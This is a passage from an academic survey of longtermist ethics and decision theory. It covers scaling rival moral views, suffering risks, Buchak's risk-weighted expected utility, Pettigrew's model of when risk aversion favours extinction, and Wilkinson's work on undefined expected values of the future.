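Adopting a bounded view may not protect against fanaticism either, unless the person is almost certain of it. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident that badness has a limit of −1 and 0.1% confident that it has none. Suppose also that the two views agree about small harms, and that one unit stands for a million miserable lives. A harm of 10^19 miserable lives then counts as at most 1 on the bounded view and 10^13 on the unbounded one, so the average weighted by confidence is about 10^10. Greaves and Ord prove a similar result for population ethics. In the cases they study, the total view or a critical-level view eventually determines the ranking as the number of lives at stake grows, however little confidence a person has in it. They have some sympathy with readers who see this as a reason to reject the averaging method.

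### Other ways of fixing the scale

The example assumes that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this assumption arbitrary. A utilitarian theory determines only the ratios between differences in value, so multiplying all its numbers by a thousand leaves the theory unchanged. Setting the best future at 1 also treats good and bad outcomes differently. A view on which the best future is worth 10,000 and the worst −1 is the mirror image of the view that is bounded only above, but this scale would shrink its numbers to 1 and −0.0001, so it would have almost no influence.

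The person could instead assume that the views agree on the difference in value between the worst future and the best, or between the worst future and extinction. The table shows the averages on four scales. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −332.7 |
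| Distance from the worst future to the best | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Distance from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise comparison (explained below) | 167 | 1,667 |

The upside-focused option is better on every scale but the one in the example. However, the first three scales share a problem, because they depend on how large a future humanity could create. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the universe within humanity's reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose a choice would create a million happy lives, and the best feasible future grows from 10^15 such lives to 10^24. If the best future is always worth 1, the value of the million lives falls from 10^−9 to 10^−18 on the unbounded view, but hardly changes on a view with a low ceiling. The unbounded view would therefore lose nearly all its influence over the choice, even though the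 choice's effects had not changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that discovering a bigger universe should have this effect.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, raise another objection to scales based on the worst and best options. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Weighted at 1%, this far outweighs the lives of her family, and she would have to tell the truth even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

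Their alternative is variance normalization, which gives every theory the same typical spread of values around its average. They defend it with a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories a person finds equally probable should have equal influence over that person's decisions. One objection is that fairness is owed to people, not theories, and that some theories may imply that more is at stake. The three authors disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare.

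They measure the spread over all the choices a person might face, using the probabilities the person would assign before having any evidence. Someone who rescaled the theories for each new choice could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fixing the probabilities in advance also avoids the cosmology objection, since later discoveries do not change the scale.

But the result can then depend on those initial probabilities. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, suppose the four futures (best, common-sense utopia, extinction and worst) are equally probable before any evidence. Dividing each view's values by their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, makes the upside-focused option better, but the safety-focused option is better if the worst future has a probability of 1% and the other three 33% each. When the worst future is less probable, the values on the view bounded only above are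 less spread out, so the method shrinks them less. Under their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the safety-focused option only slightly better.

They also try comparing the views in pairs, according to what each says:

- On both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, suffering adds up without limit. It is natural to suppose that they agree on how bad the worst future is, which makes it −10,000 on both. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view.
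- The two bounded views agree on every choice among good futures, so they presumably agree that the best one is worth 1.

On this scale, the stakes are by far the highest under the unbounded view when the best future is possible, and the upside-focused option is about ten times better than the safety-focused one. The comparison seems less arbitrary than the others because it uses the content of the views. However, it assumes that people who give suffering priority think happiness matters less. Many would say instead that suffering matters more, and in the example of the person with 80% confidence in a tenfold weight, switching between these two descriptions changed the sign of the result.

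In a footnote to the collected *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill (2025) mentions another reason to doubt that unbounded views should have so much influence. If supporters of such a view could choose in advance where it would have the most influence, they would choose worlds where people could create far more value than is possible in this one. The view should therefore have little influence here.

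The difficulty remains when a person divides their confidence among several scales. If the two bounded views always value the best future at 1, the upside-focused option wins with only about 18% confidence in the pairwise scale and the rest in the original one. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) finds it somewhat plausible that the scale with the highest stakes will usually determine the choice, but worries that this becomes fanatical when a person has very little confidence in that scale.

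### Whether moral uncertainty favors reducing suffering

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people who are unsure how suffering compares with happiness should give more weight to relieving suffering than to promoting happiness. Some plausible views give suffering more weight, others weigh the two equally, and no reasonable view gives suffering less. Any average of these views therefore gives suffering some extra weight.

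This argument is convincing for ordinary choices but less clearly so for astronomical ones, because if badness has a limit, additional suffering can count for very little once there is enough of it. The argument also doesn't determine how large the extra weight should be. MacAskill estimates a weight between four and ten in draft work that he cites in *Better Futures*. In the example with 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, survival is worth 20 if the weight is four and −40 if it is ten.

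MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord warn against drawing practical conclusions from one such argument at a time. For example, the argument that moral uncertainty favors vegetarianism because no view forbids eating vegetables leaves out an implication of the total view. On that view, buying meat from animals with good lives can be better than not buying it, because demand for meat brings such animals into existence. Similarly, someone unsure whether creating happy people makes the world better or is neutral has some reason to create people whose lives would be good enough. Moral uncertainty increases the weight of future suffering, but it also gives a reason to value a large, happy future, even to people who think happy lives add nothing.

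### Common ground on reducing s-risks

People may not need to agree on how much bad outcomes weigh if they can agree on what to do. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, lists aims that suffering-focused longtermists share with those who mainly want humanity to flourish. These aims include spreading concern for all sentient beings, avoiding wars between great powers, examining the risks of new technologies before developing them, and keeping malevolent leaders from gaining permanent power. All of them would improve the future if humanity survives. Baumann leaves out pure extinction-risk reduction, which many value systems favor but some suffering-focused views do not.

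*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that people with virtually any view can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable if all else is equal, and that reducing them can be "a shared priority" for people who base ethics on consequences, duties or virtues.

The claim about equal conditions is well supported. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, moving one percentage point of probability from the worst future to extinction is an improvement on all three views. This is true however each view's numbers are scaled, because multiplying them by a positive constant cannot turn an improvement into a loss. Even someone who thinks moral theories can't be compared can accept it.

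But in most real choices, all else is not equal. The safety-focused option eliminates a 10% chance of the worst future, but it also lowers the chance of the best one from 70% to 5%, and on the unbounded view that loss far outweighs the gain. People would disagree in the same way about a policy that prevented s-risks by keeping humanity on Earth.

Whether s-risks should be a shared priority is a different matter, because people also have to compare reducing them with other good uses of the same effort. Suppose some amount of money could either move one percentage point of probability from the worst future to extinction or move three points from extinction to the best future. With equal confidence in the three views, the average gains are:

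| Scale | One point less of the worst future | Three points more of the best future |
|---|---|---|
| Views agree on the distance from extinction to the best future | 33.3 | 0.03 |
| Pairwise comparison | 66.7 | 100 |

Both projects are improvements on all three views, but the choice between them depends on the scale and on how much each project would change the probabilities. MacAskill currently suspects that making good futures better is generally more important than reducing s-risks, even with a weight of four to ten on suffering. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad things. He also notes that many people who work on s-risks have come to doubt that they can predict the effects of their work.

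## Risk aversion and the weight of the worst case

The methods in the last section all rank gambles by multiplying values by probabilities, whichever moral views the values come from. A cautious person may object to this. If a future has a 60% chance of being wonderful and a 1% chance of being terrible, they may want the terrible outcome to count for more than its 1%, simply because it is the worst that could happen.

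Risk aversion here means a rule for choosing. A risk-averse person can count every unit of happiness and suffering equally and still give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. This is easy to confuse with two views about value. The first gives suffering extra weight, even when a terrible future is certain. The second, as on the bounded views, is that happiness has diminishing value. Someone who holds it will hesitate to stake a good future on a chance of one twice as large, because the larger one is less than twice as good.

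Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets exactly the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip has the higher expected value (50 against 49), but it seems perfectly rational to choose the first. A defender of expected value might suspect that Sheila doesn't really value 100 species at twice as much as 50. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no such adjustment can explain. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the gamble:

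| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, but C to D. On the last 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the other 89, A and B pay the same as each other, as do C and D. Under expected value theory, anyone who prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C, whatever value they put on each prize. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, notes that some defenders of the theory redescribe the outcomes to include feelings such as regret. Losing with A might hurt more than losing with C, because the person gave up a certain million.

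### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak instead changes how probabilities enter the sum. In risk-weighted expected utility, which Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies to public policy, the first step is to order an option's outcomes from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ. The option's value is then

*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁),

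where *P*₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as *u*₂, and so on. The calculation starts from the worst case and adds each possible improvement on it. The risk function *r* rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements count for less than their probabilities, and the person is risk-averse. With that function and a suitable value for money, the formula yields the common preferences in Allais's choices. It also gives finite answers to some sums that otherwise have none, a problem for the next section.

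In an earlier example, survival had a 60% chance of a future worth 100, a 1% chance of one worth −1,000 and a 39% chance of one worth nothing. Its expected value was 50. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², its value is

−1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.6² × 100 = −1,000 + 980.1 + 36 = 16.1.

The weight of the terrible future has almost doubled, from 1% to 1.99%, and the weight of the good future has fallen from 60% to 36%. Survival is still better than extinction, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*³ the value of survival falls to −8.1.

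According to Buchak, attitudes to risk matter most in choices that people face only once. Offered either a certain $4 or a coin flip for $10, a bold person might take the flip and a cautious one might take the $4. If they could repeat the choice a thousand times, both would probably take the flips, because the average payout would almost certainly be about $5 per flip. Humanity has only one future, so it can't average out its risks in this way.

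### Pettigrew's model

Pettigrew applies Buchak's rule to a donor who accepts the total view and has three options: do nothing, give to a "Happy Future Fund" that works to prevent extinction, or give to a "Quiet End Foundation" that works toward a peaceful, painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. In each of the two long extreme futures, ten billion people are alive at any one time for a billion years, for a total of 10^19 years of life.

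| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Change with the Happy Future Fund | Change with the Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 10^−5 | +1.01 × 10^−10 | −1.01 × 10^−10 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 0.99 | +10^−5 | −10^−5 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 10^−2 | −10^−5 | +10^−5 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 10^−7 | +1.01 × 10^−12 | −1.01 × 10^−12 |

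Each donation changes the probability of extinction by 10^−5. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand" in the text, but uses 10^−5 in his tables.) The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion to their original size. Since the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, a donation that lowers the probability of extinction adds a hundred times more probability to the happy future than to the miserable one.

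The Happy Future Fund therefore raises expected value by about 10^9 units, or a billion years of extraordinarily happy life, and the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about the same amount. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

For a risk-averse donor with *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k*, the ranking reverses when *k* is above about 1.41. The table breaks down the Happy Future Fund's advantage over doing nothing, in millions of units.

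| Effect of the donation | *k* = 1 (expected value) | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Mediocre future more likely than extinction | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

With *k* = 1.5, doing nothing is better than giving to the Happy Future Fund, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation is better still. That level of caution is only moderate, since a birdwatcher with the same attitude would accept a guarantee of seeing about 35 species in place of an even chance of seeing 100.

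The second table also shows that the ranking reverses mainly because the donor declines to bet on a very improbable happy future, not because of dread of the miserable one. The happy future loses more than 99% of its weight, because 10^−5 raised to the power 1.5 is only about 3 × 10^−8, while the miserable future's weight rises by only half. If the happy future had a probability of 50% and the miserable one 0.5%, the ratio between their probabilities would be the same, but *k* would have to reach about 7.7 before the ranking reversed.

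Pettigrew finds that when *k* is at least 1.5, the ranking stays the same whatever the initial probability of extinction, and whether the donation has a larger or smaller effect. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't help the Happy Future Fund if it scales up the good and the bad equally. The ranking can change if art and knowledge make the happy future better without any matching evil in the miserable one. It holds if art and knowledge multiply the happy future's value by up to about 2.5 when *k* = 1.5, or up to about 8 when *k* = 1.6. The ranking is also fragile if both charities spend some of the money on making any surviving future better.

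The probability of the miserable future matters even more. If it were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the improved chance of a mediocre future would outweigh the added misery for any *k* below about 200. Few people could say which probability is closer to the truth.

Pettigrew presents the result as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the total view or with judging acts only by their consequences, and says he does not know which conclusion to draw. He hopes readers will think harder about risk, but does not want the paper to redirect anyone's donations.

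The model also leaves out the rest of the universe. Buchak's rule never favors a stochastically dominated option, so Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty applies to it. If the total value elsewhere is uncertain enough, with heavy enough tails, the option with the higher expected value is better for a cautious donor too. (A later section considers whether evidential reasoning can cancel risk aversion in a similar way.)

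### Choosing for people who cannot be asked

So far the argument concerns only donors who happen to be cautious. Buchak argues that anyone choosing for others must be cautious by default. Under her Risk Principle, people should use the risk attitude of the person they are choosing for if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

Her example is a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of the car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them anywhere without working belts, but doesn't need it to have the belts repaired and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to skip the repair. With ordinary tastes, neither option is the default, so someone buying ice cream for a friend may guess between chocolate and vanilla.

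Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. This limit excludes maximin, the rule of looking only at the worst outcome. A later section covers similar rules for artificial agents. For functions of the form *p*^*k*, the limit is a *k* of about 2.6. That value is easily high enough to favor extinction in Pettigrew's original model, but it is far too low when the chance of a happy future is 50% and the chance of a miserable one is 0.5%.

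Buchak applies the principle to climate change. In a simplified example, an unrestricted policy gives future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of a life worth 500. A strict policy lowers the chance of disaster to 1%, but life without the disaster is worth 0. The unrestricted policy has the higher expected value, −25 against −100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, the risk-weighted values are about −764 for the unrestricted policy and −248 for the strict one, so the strict policy is better. Since nobody knows how future people feel about risk, Buchak concludes that policies which mainly affect them should be very cautious.

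Pettigrew thinks the principle goes too far, because even a one-in-a-million chance that someone would reject a risk could be enough to rule it out. In his example, a mountaineer leads a group of eight roped together and can't consult the others. Five would risk serious injury to reach the summit, and three would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down, which suggests giving cautious people extra influence but not a veto. He limits this to choices that could cause harm. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and he expects future people will be too, so even a bold donor may have to choose as a cautious one would.

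Others draw the opposite lesson from the fact that someone else bears the risk. Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be risk-averse about their own lives but should maximize expected welfare when choosing for others. In a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) connected taking risks for one person with distributing benefits and burdens among several. On that approach, how much a possible misfortune should count depends partly on what people owe to the worst off.

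### Mogensen on respect for other people's attitudes

Mogensen objects that respecting other people's attitudes to risk does not lead to Pettigrew's calculation. Mogensen's 2022 working paper of the same title gives an example in which Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function *p*².

- **Adding people together first:** total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so there is no risk in the total and the flip is better.
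- **Applying the risk function to each person first:** the flip is worth 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, or 5.5 in all, so leaving things as they are is better.

Pettigrew adds up people's welfare first. But Afryea and Beom-seok would both refuse the flip, so it is odd to impose it on them out of respect for their caution. In response to a similar case, Pettigrew argues that any plausible theory aimed at the greatest total must sometimes overrule everyone's preferences. Mogensen accepts this, but thinks it undermines the appeal to respect. If only outcomes matter, it is unclear why anyone should defer to other people's attitudes to risk.

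In a later response, Pettigrew says that the aim of producing good outcomes leaves open which risk function to use, and that only the choice of function needs to be justifiable to the people affected. Mogensen answers that this requirement would still have to come from some ideal other than producing good outcomes. A person moved by that ideal would also care that both people prefer to refuse the flip. This seems right, though it doesn't affect donors who are cautious because of their own attitudes to risk.

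Applying the risk function to each person first also creates a problem when the choice affects who exists. Someone who might never be born has no level of welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist, so the formula lacks an input for those outcomes. Restricting the calculation to people who are certain to exist would leave out almost everyone in the far future.

One possible repair is to work out each possible population's prospects separately and then apply the risk function again across populations. Mogensen tests it on three equally likely outcomes:

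| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists |

Each outcome has a different population, so the method applies the formula directly to the totals of 4, 10 and 10. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the result is about 6.7. Suppose Csaba also exists in outcome 3, with a life worth 1. Outcomes 2 and 3 then contain the same people, so the method first applies the risk function to each person's prospects across those two outcomes. The combined value of the two outcomes drops to 5.25, and the overall result drops to about 4.6. Adding a life worth living, with no change for anyone else, makes the gamble look much worse. Mogensen knows of no method that avoids such results and still respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed.

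### Future people whose attitudes depend on the choice

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that there is much reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If such an attitude only expresses how someone likes to pursue their goals, it needn't be part of their interests. They find it more natural to explain the intuition that the mountaineer should go down by appealing to a duty not to expose others to serious harm without consent, though they do not claim that people have such a duty. This duty would also allow a doctor to perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

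They add that choices about the future affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk those people will have. In their example, someone can have a child now or ten years later. The earlier child has an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up cautious. The later child is certain to have a fairly satisfying life, and will grow up bold. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other, because a cautious person would favor the certain life and a bold person would favor the gamble.

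If the parent judges each option by the attitude to risk of the child who would result from it, the parent may have to prefer the child with the worse prospects. Suppose the two possible children face the same gamble, except that the cautious one's life would be slightly better whatever happened. When each child's gamble is judged by that child's own attitude, the bold child's can still score higher.

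Pettigrew suggests being cautious if every population that might exist would favor caution. In his model, they would all favor it if each had a *k* above 1.41. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think such agreement is unlikely and point out that the puzzles return if populations are cautious to different degrees.

### Reducing bad futures directly

Even a very cautious donor has better options than the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that working against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism, may be more effective. Whatever a person's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the probability of such a future is better if it makes a mediocre or happy future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

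The numbers in Pettigrew's model strengthen this objection. Raising the probability of extinction by 10^−5 lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about 10^−12. A project that cut the probability of the miserable future by one 100,000th of its current value would achieve the same reduction without giving up any chance of a good future. The Quiet End Foundation would be the better choice only if direct work were extraordinarily ineffective.

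Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Like the critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, they warn that violent attempts could leave the world worse.

Their last example separates the wish to avoid suffering from the wish to avoid risk. There is a 30% chance that Earth and another planet will both become dystopias, each worth −100, and a 70% chance that both will become utopias, each worth 100. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilization from arising on the other planet, and then die out whether or not the technology works. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², dying out now has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5.

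Waiting halves the chances of both a dystopia (from 30% to 15%) and a utopia (from 70% to 35%), but the formula shrinks the weight of the utopia more. Someone who simply counted suffering three times as heavily would get −20 for dying out now and −10 for waiting. That person therefore has a reason to keep humanity going so that it can help elsewhere, while the risk-averse person does not.

### Fear of bad worlds and fear of making no difference

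People who call themselves risk-averse may fear that the world will turn out badly, or that their own efforts will achieve nothing. These fears can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the world has a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000 and a 1% chance of a triumph worth 1,000, and otherwise has a value of 0. The table compares three projects with the same expected benefit, using *r*(*p*) = *p*².

| Project | Expected benefit | Benefit when the rule applies to the world | Benefit when the rule applies to the difference made |
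|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the chance of disaster to 0.9% | 1 | 1.98 | 0.001 |
| Raise the chance of triumph to 1.1% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Add 1 unit for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One project might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster, while another is certain to do some good. Someone who is risk averse about how badly the world turns out prefers the first project, while someone who is risk averse about making no difference prefers the second. The first kind of risk aversion is therefore a reason to do more of most work on s-risks, and the second is a reason to do less. The second kind is a difference-making view, so it shares the problems those views have with stochastic dominance.

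Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, models both attitudes for real charitable projects. It also covers ambiguity aversion, or caution about acting when the probabilities are very uncertain. The table gives some results as powers of ten of benefit per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The scores are comparable mainly within a column. Both existential-risk projects have effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

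| Project | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst, with strong ambiguity aversion | Making a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, high-risk project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Existential risk, safer project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aversion to the worst outcomes leaves the two existential-risk projects at the top, but moderate aversion to making no difference puts both below doing nothing. Requiring at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up a certainty of saving 10 is enough to rule out every existential-risk project in the study, whereas expected value requires only a 1% chance. Ambiguity aversion penalizes the high-risk project because that project might backfire, but hardly affects the safer one.

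Rethink Priorities and Pettigrew seem to disagree about what Buchak's rule implies for extinction because their models include different worst outcomes. Rethink Priorities' bad states combine the loss of humanity's future with intense suffering among hens and shrimp, and none of them is a long future full of misery. Preventing extinction therefore insures against the worst case. In Pettigrew's model, which does include such a future, preventing extinction makes the worst case more likely. Duffy lists future suffering risks as a possible extension of the Rethink Priorities model.

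## When the expected value has no definite answer

Most of the models in earlier sections contain only a handful of possible futures, so their expected values are always defined. A realistic forecast would include futures of every size. If the probabilities of good and bad futures both fall slowly enough as the futures get larger, the expected value can be undefined, even though each future contains only a finite amount of happiness and suffering.

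A well-known example is the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described in 2004. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The result is good if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss and bad if it comes on an even-numbered one.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | −2 | 2.67 | −4 | 6.4 |
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
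| Value × probability | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

In this order, the products in the last row add up to about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). But nothing about the game makes this the right order. Taking four bad outcomes after each good one gives a total of 0, and taking sixteen gives −0.69. Wilkinson points out that reordering the outcomes can produce any total. This is because the good outcomes alone contribute an infinite positive amount and the bad ones alone an infinite negative amount. In Russell's coin games, every outcome was bad, so the expected harm was infinite but its sign was clear.

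The Agnesi game can have any number *v* as its outcome, with probability density 1/(π(1 + *v*²)). The curve is symmetric around zero, so zero looks like the obvious expected value. But an outcome above 1,000 is only about ten times less likely than one above 100, so each further power of ten adds about 0.73 to the good side of the sum, without end, and subtracts the same from the bad side. If someone ignores all outcomes below −*a* or above *b*, the sum is

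(1/2π) ln((1 + *b*²)/(1 + *a*²)).

This is zero when *b* = *a*. As the cut-offs grow, it approaches about +0.22 when *b* = 2*a* and about −0.22 when *a* = 2*b*. Two people who agree about every probability can therefore disagree about the sign, if one counts good futures further out than bad ones and the other does the opposite.

### Whether the real future is like this

Wilkinson argues that the value of the real future may well have no defined expectation. His main argument has six premises:

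1. Lives count equally whenever and wherever they occur, and their value adds up.
2. Life has some chance of lasting beyond the point where present evidence supports any specific predictions.
3. By then it may have spread into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate distant galaxies so quickly that nothing can travel between them.
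4. In any period, each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out.
5. Total value is roughly proportional to the number of years all the clusters survive, added together, and the average year could be good or bad.
6. If this model has any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, because mixing an undefined expectation with a defined one leaves it undefined.

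The tails are so heavy because of the fourth premise. Suppose each cluster has a 1% chance per year of dying out. If it also has a 0.9% chance per year of founding another, one cluster leads to an average of 1,000 cluster-years (1/(0.01 − 0.009)). At 0.99%, the average is 10,000. At exactly 1%, it is infinite, although all the clusters are still certain to die out eventually. Above 1%, the clusters might never all die out, so the future itself could be infinite.

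Wilkinson represents the finite case with a simpler distribution called the Aquila game, in which a future at least 100 times as large is only 10 times less likely. Good and bad futures are equally probable in the basic version, while a skewed version makes one kind more probable.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The expansion that isolates the clusters also cuts them off from new places to settle, and only about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Reproducing forever would require something more exotic, such as creating new universes, and Wilkinson describes the physics of this as unsettled. He replies that nobody knows that endless growth is impossible, and that any probability above zero is enough for the argument.

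This answer makes the argument depend on refusing to rule things out. Wilkinson himself hesitates over a quicker argument of the same kind, that somebody might one day play the Pasadena game. He notes that a person can give every possible outcome a nonzero probability without doing the same for every possible probability distribution over outcomes. The cluster model is less far-fetched than the Pasadena game, but someone could make the same reply to it. Anyone who ignores sufficiently small probabilities could also ignore the model.

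A less exotic assumption leads to a similar problem. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, considers a civilization whose annual risk of extinction is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. For any given risk, the average lifespan in years is one divided by that risk, and very small risks are likely enough to make the overall expected lifespan infinite. If the average quality of life could also be either good or bad, the expected value would again be undefined.

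Assuming that physics sets some limit solves the mathematical problem but not the practical one. If good futures in the basic Aquila game cannot be larger than *b*, nor bad ones larger than *a*, the expected value is definite and roughly proportional to √*b* − √*a*. But its sign depends on which limit is larger, and few people could give even a rough estimate of either.

### Extending expected value theory

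If expected values are undefined, someone who relies on them alone cannot say that two options with the same prospects are equally good. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a person chooses between two breakfast cereals that lead to identical prospects for the future. Neither option has an expected value, so the person cannot judge them equally good. The person also cannot say that saving a child's life is an improvement, even if it makes every possible outcome better by the same amount.

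One proposed repair, Relative Expectation Theory, compares two options percentile by percentile. It takes the difference between their median outcomes, between their 90th-percentile outcomes, and so on, and then averages these differences. This works for the cereals and the child, but it fails when the choice affects the probability of extinction, because the differences then have heavy tails too.

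Wilkinson therefore proposes Invariant Value Theory. The steps are:

1. Arrange an option's outcomes from worst to best.
2. Ignore the same small probability at each end, such as the worst 1% and the best 1%.
3. Add up the values of the remaining outcomes, weighted by probability.
4. Make the ignored portions smaller and smaller, and see whether the sum approaches a fixed number.

If it does, that number is the option's value, and it equals the ordinary expected value whenever one exists. The Agnesi game and the basic Aquila game both get a value of 0, because their good and bad sides cancel at every step of the trimming. A stronger version applies the same trimming to the point-by-point differences between two options. It can also rank options that change the present, the probability of extinction and the quality of the future at once.

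Ignoring twice as much probability at the top of the Agnesi game as at the bottom would give a value of −0.22. Wilkinson defends trimming both ends equally because only this method always values a prospect that is symmetric around some number at exactly that number. This is a good reason for someone who is neutral about risk, but someone who gives the worst outcomes extra weight would not accept that symmetric prospects should be valued this way.

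The theory also violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better. Wilkinson thinks this is tolerable, since he has shown elsewhere that any theory that satisfies Independence in these cases must violate some other very plausible condition.

The results are extreme when good and bad outcomes are not equally likely. Suppose an Agnesi game has a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 40% chance of a bad one, with the same spread of sizes on both sides. Ignoring the most extreme 1% of the probability at each end gives a sum of about 0.57. Ignoring a millionth gives 1.74, and ignoring a trillionth gives 3.50. The sum grows without limit as less is ignored, so the game is better than any finite benefit. With the percentages reversed, it is worse than any finite harm.

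The skewed Aquila game behaves in the same way. Even a slight reduction in extinction risk is better than any finite benefit to people alive today if the future is skewed toward happiness, and worse than any finite harm to them if it is skewed toward misery. The earlier disagreement about whether the future has positive expected value would then matter infinitely, and a 51% chance of a good future would be enough to settle it.

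That last step depends on the good and bad tails having the same shape, which Wilkinson assumes for simplicity. If the probability of very large bad futures fell even slightly more slowly with size than that of very large good ones, the bad futures would outweigh the good ones, even if 99% of all futures were good. The sign would then depend on the most remote futures, about which there is no evidence. Wilkinson also warns that his theory might fail under more complicated models of the future.

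### The argument for a different attitude to risk

The other response is to give up risk neutrality. In the 2022 version of his paper, Wilkinson calls this a surprising argument for risk aversion. A person could measure each future by the fourth root of the size of its value, keeping the sign, so that a future 10,000 times as good counts for only 10 times as much. This shrinks the tails enough to give the Aquila game a finite expectation, which a square root would not do. With the fourth root, all the examples above have answers.

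However, this kind of risk aversion does not give extra weight to the worst case. To limit the effect of extremely bad outcomes, it must also count a future 10,000 times as bad as only 10 times as bad. The person would then prefer a 9% chance of the worse future (0.09 × 10 = 0.9) to the certainty of the less bad one, which counts as 1, even though the gamble has 900 times as much expected suffering. Wilkinson acknowledges that the proposal combines risk aversion about great goods with risk-seeking about great evils.

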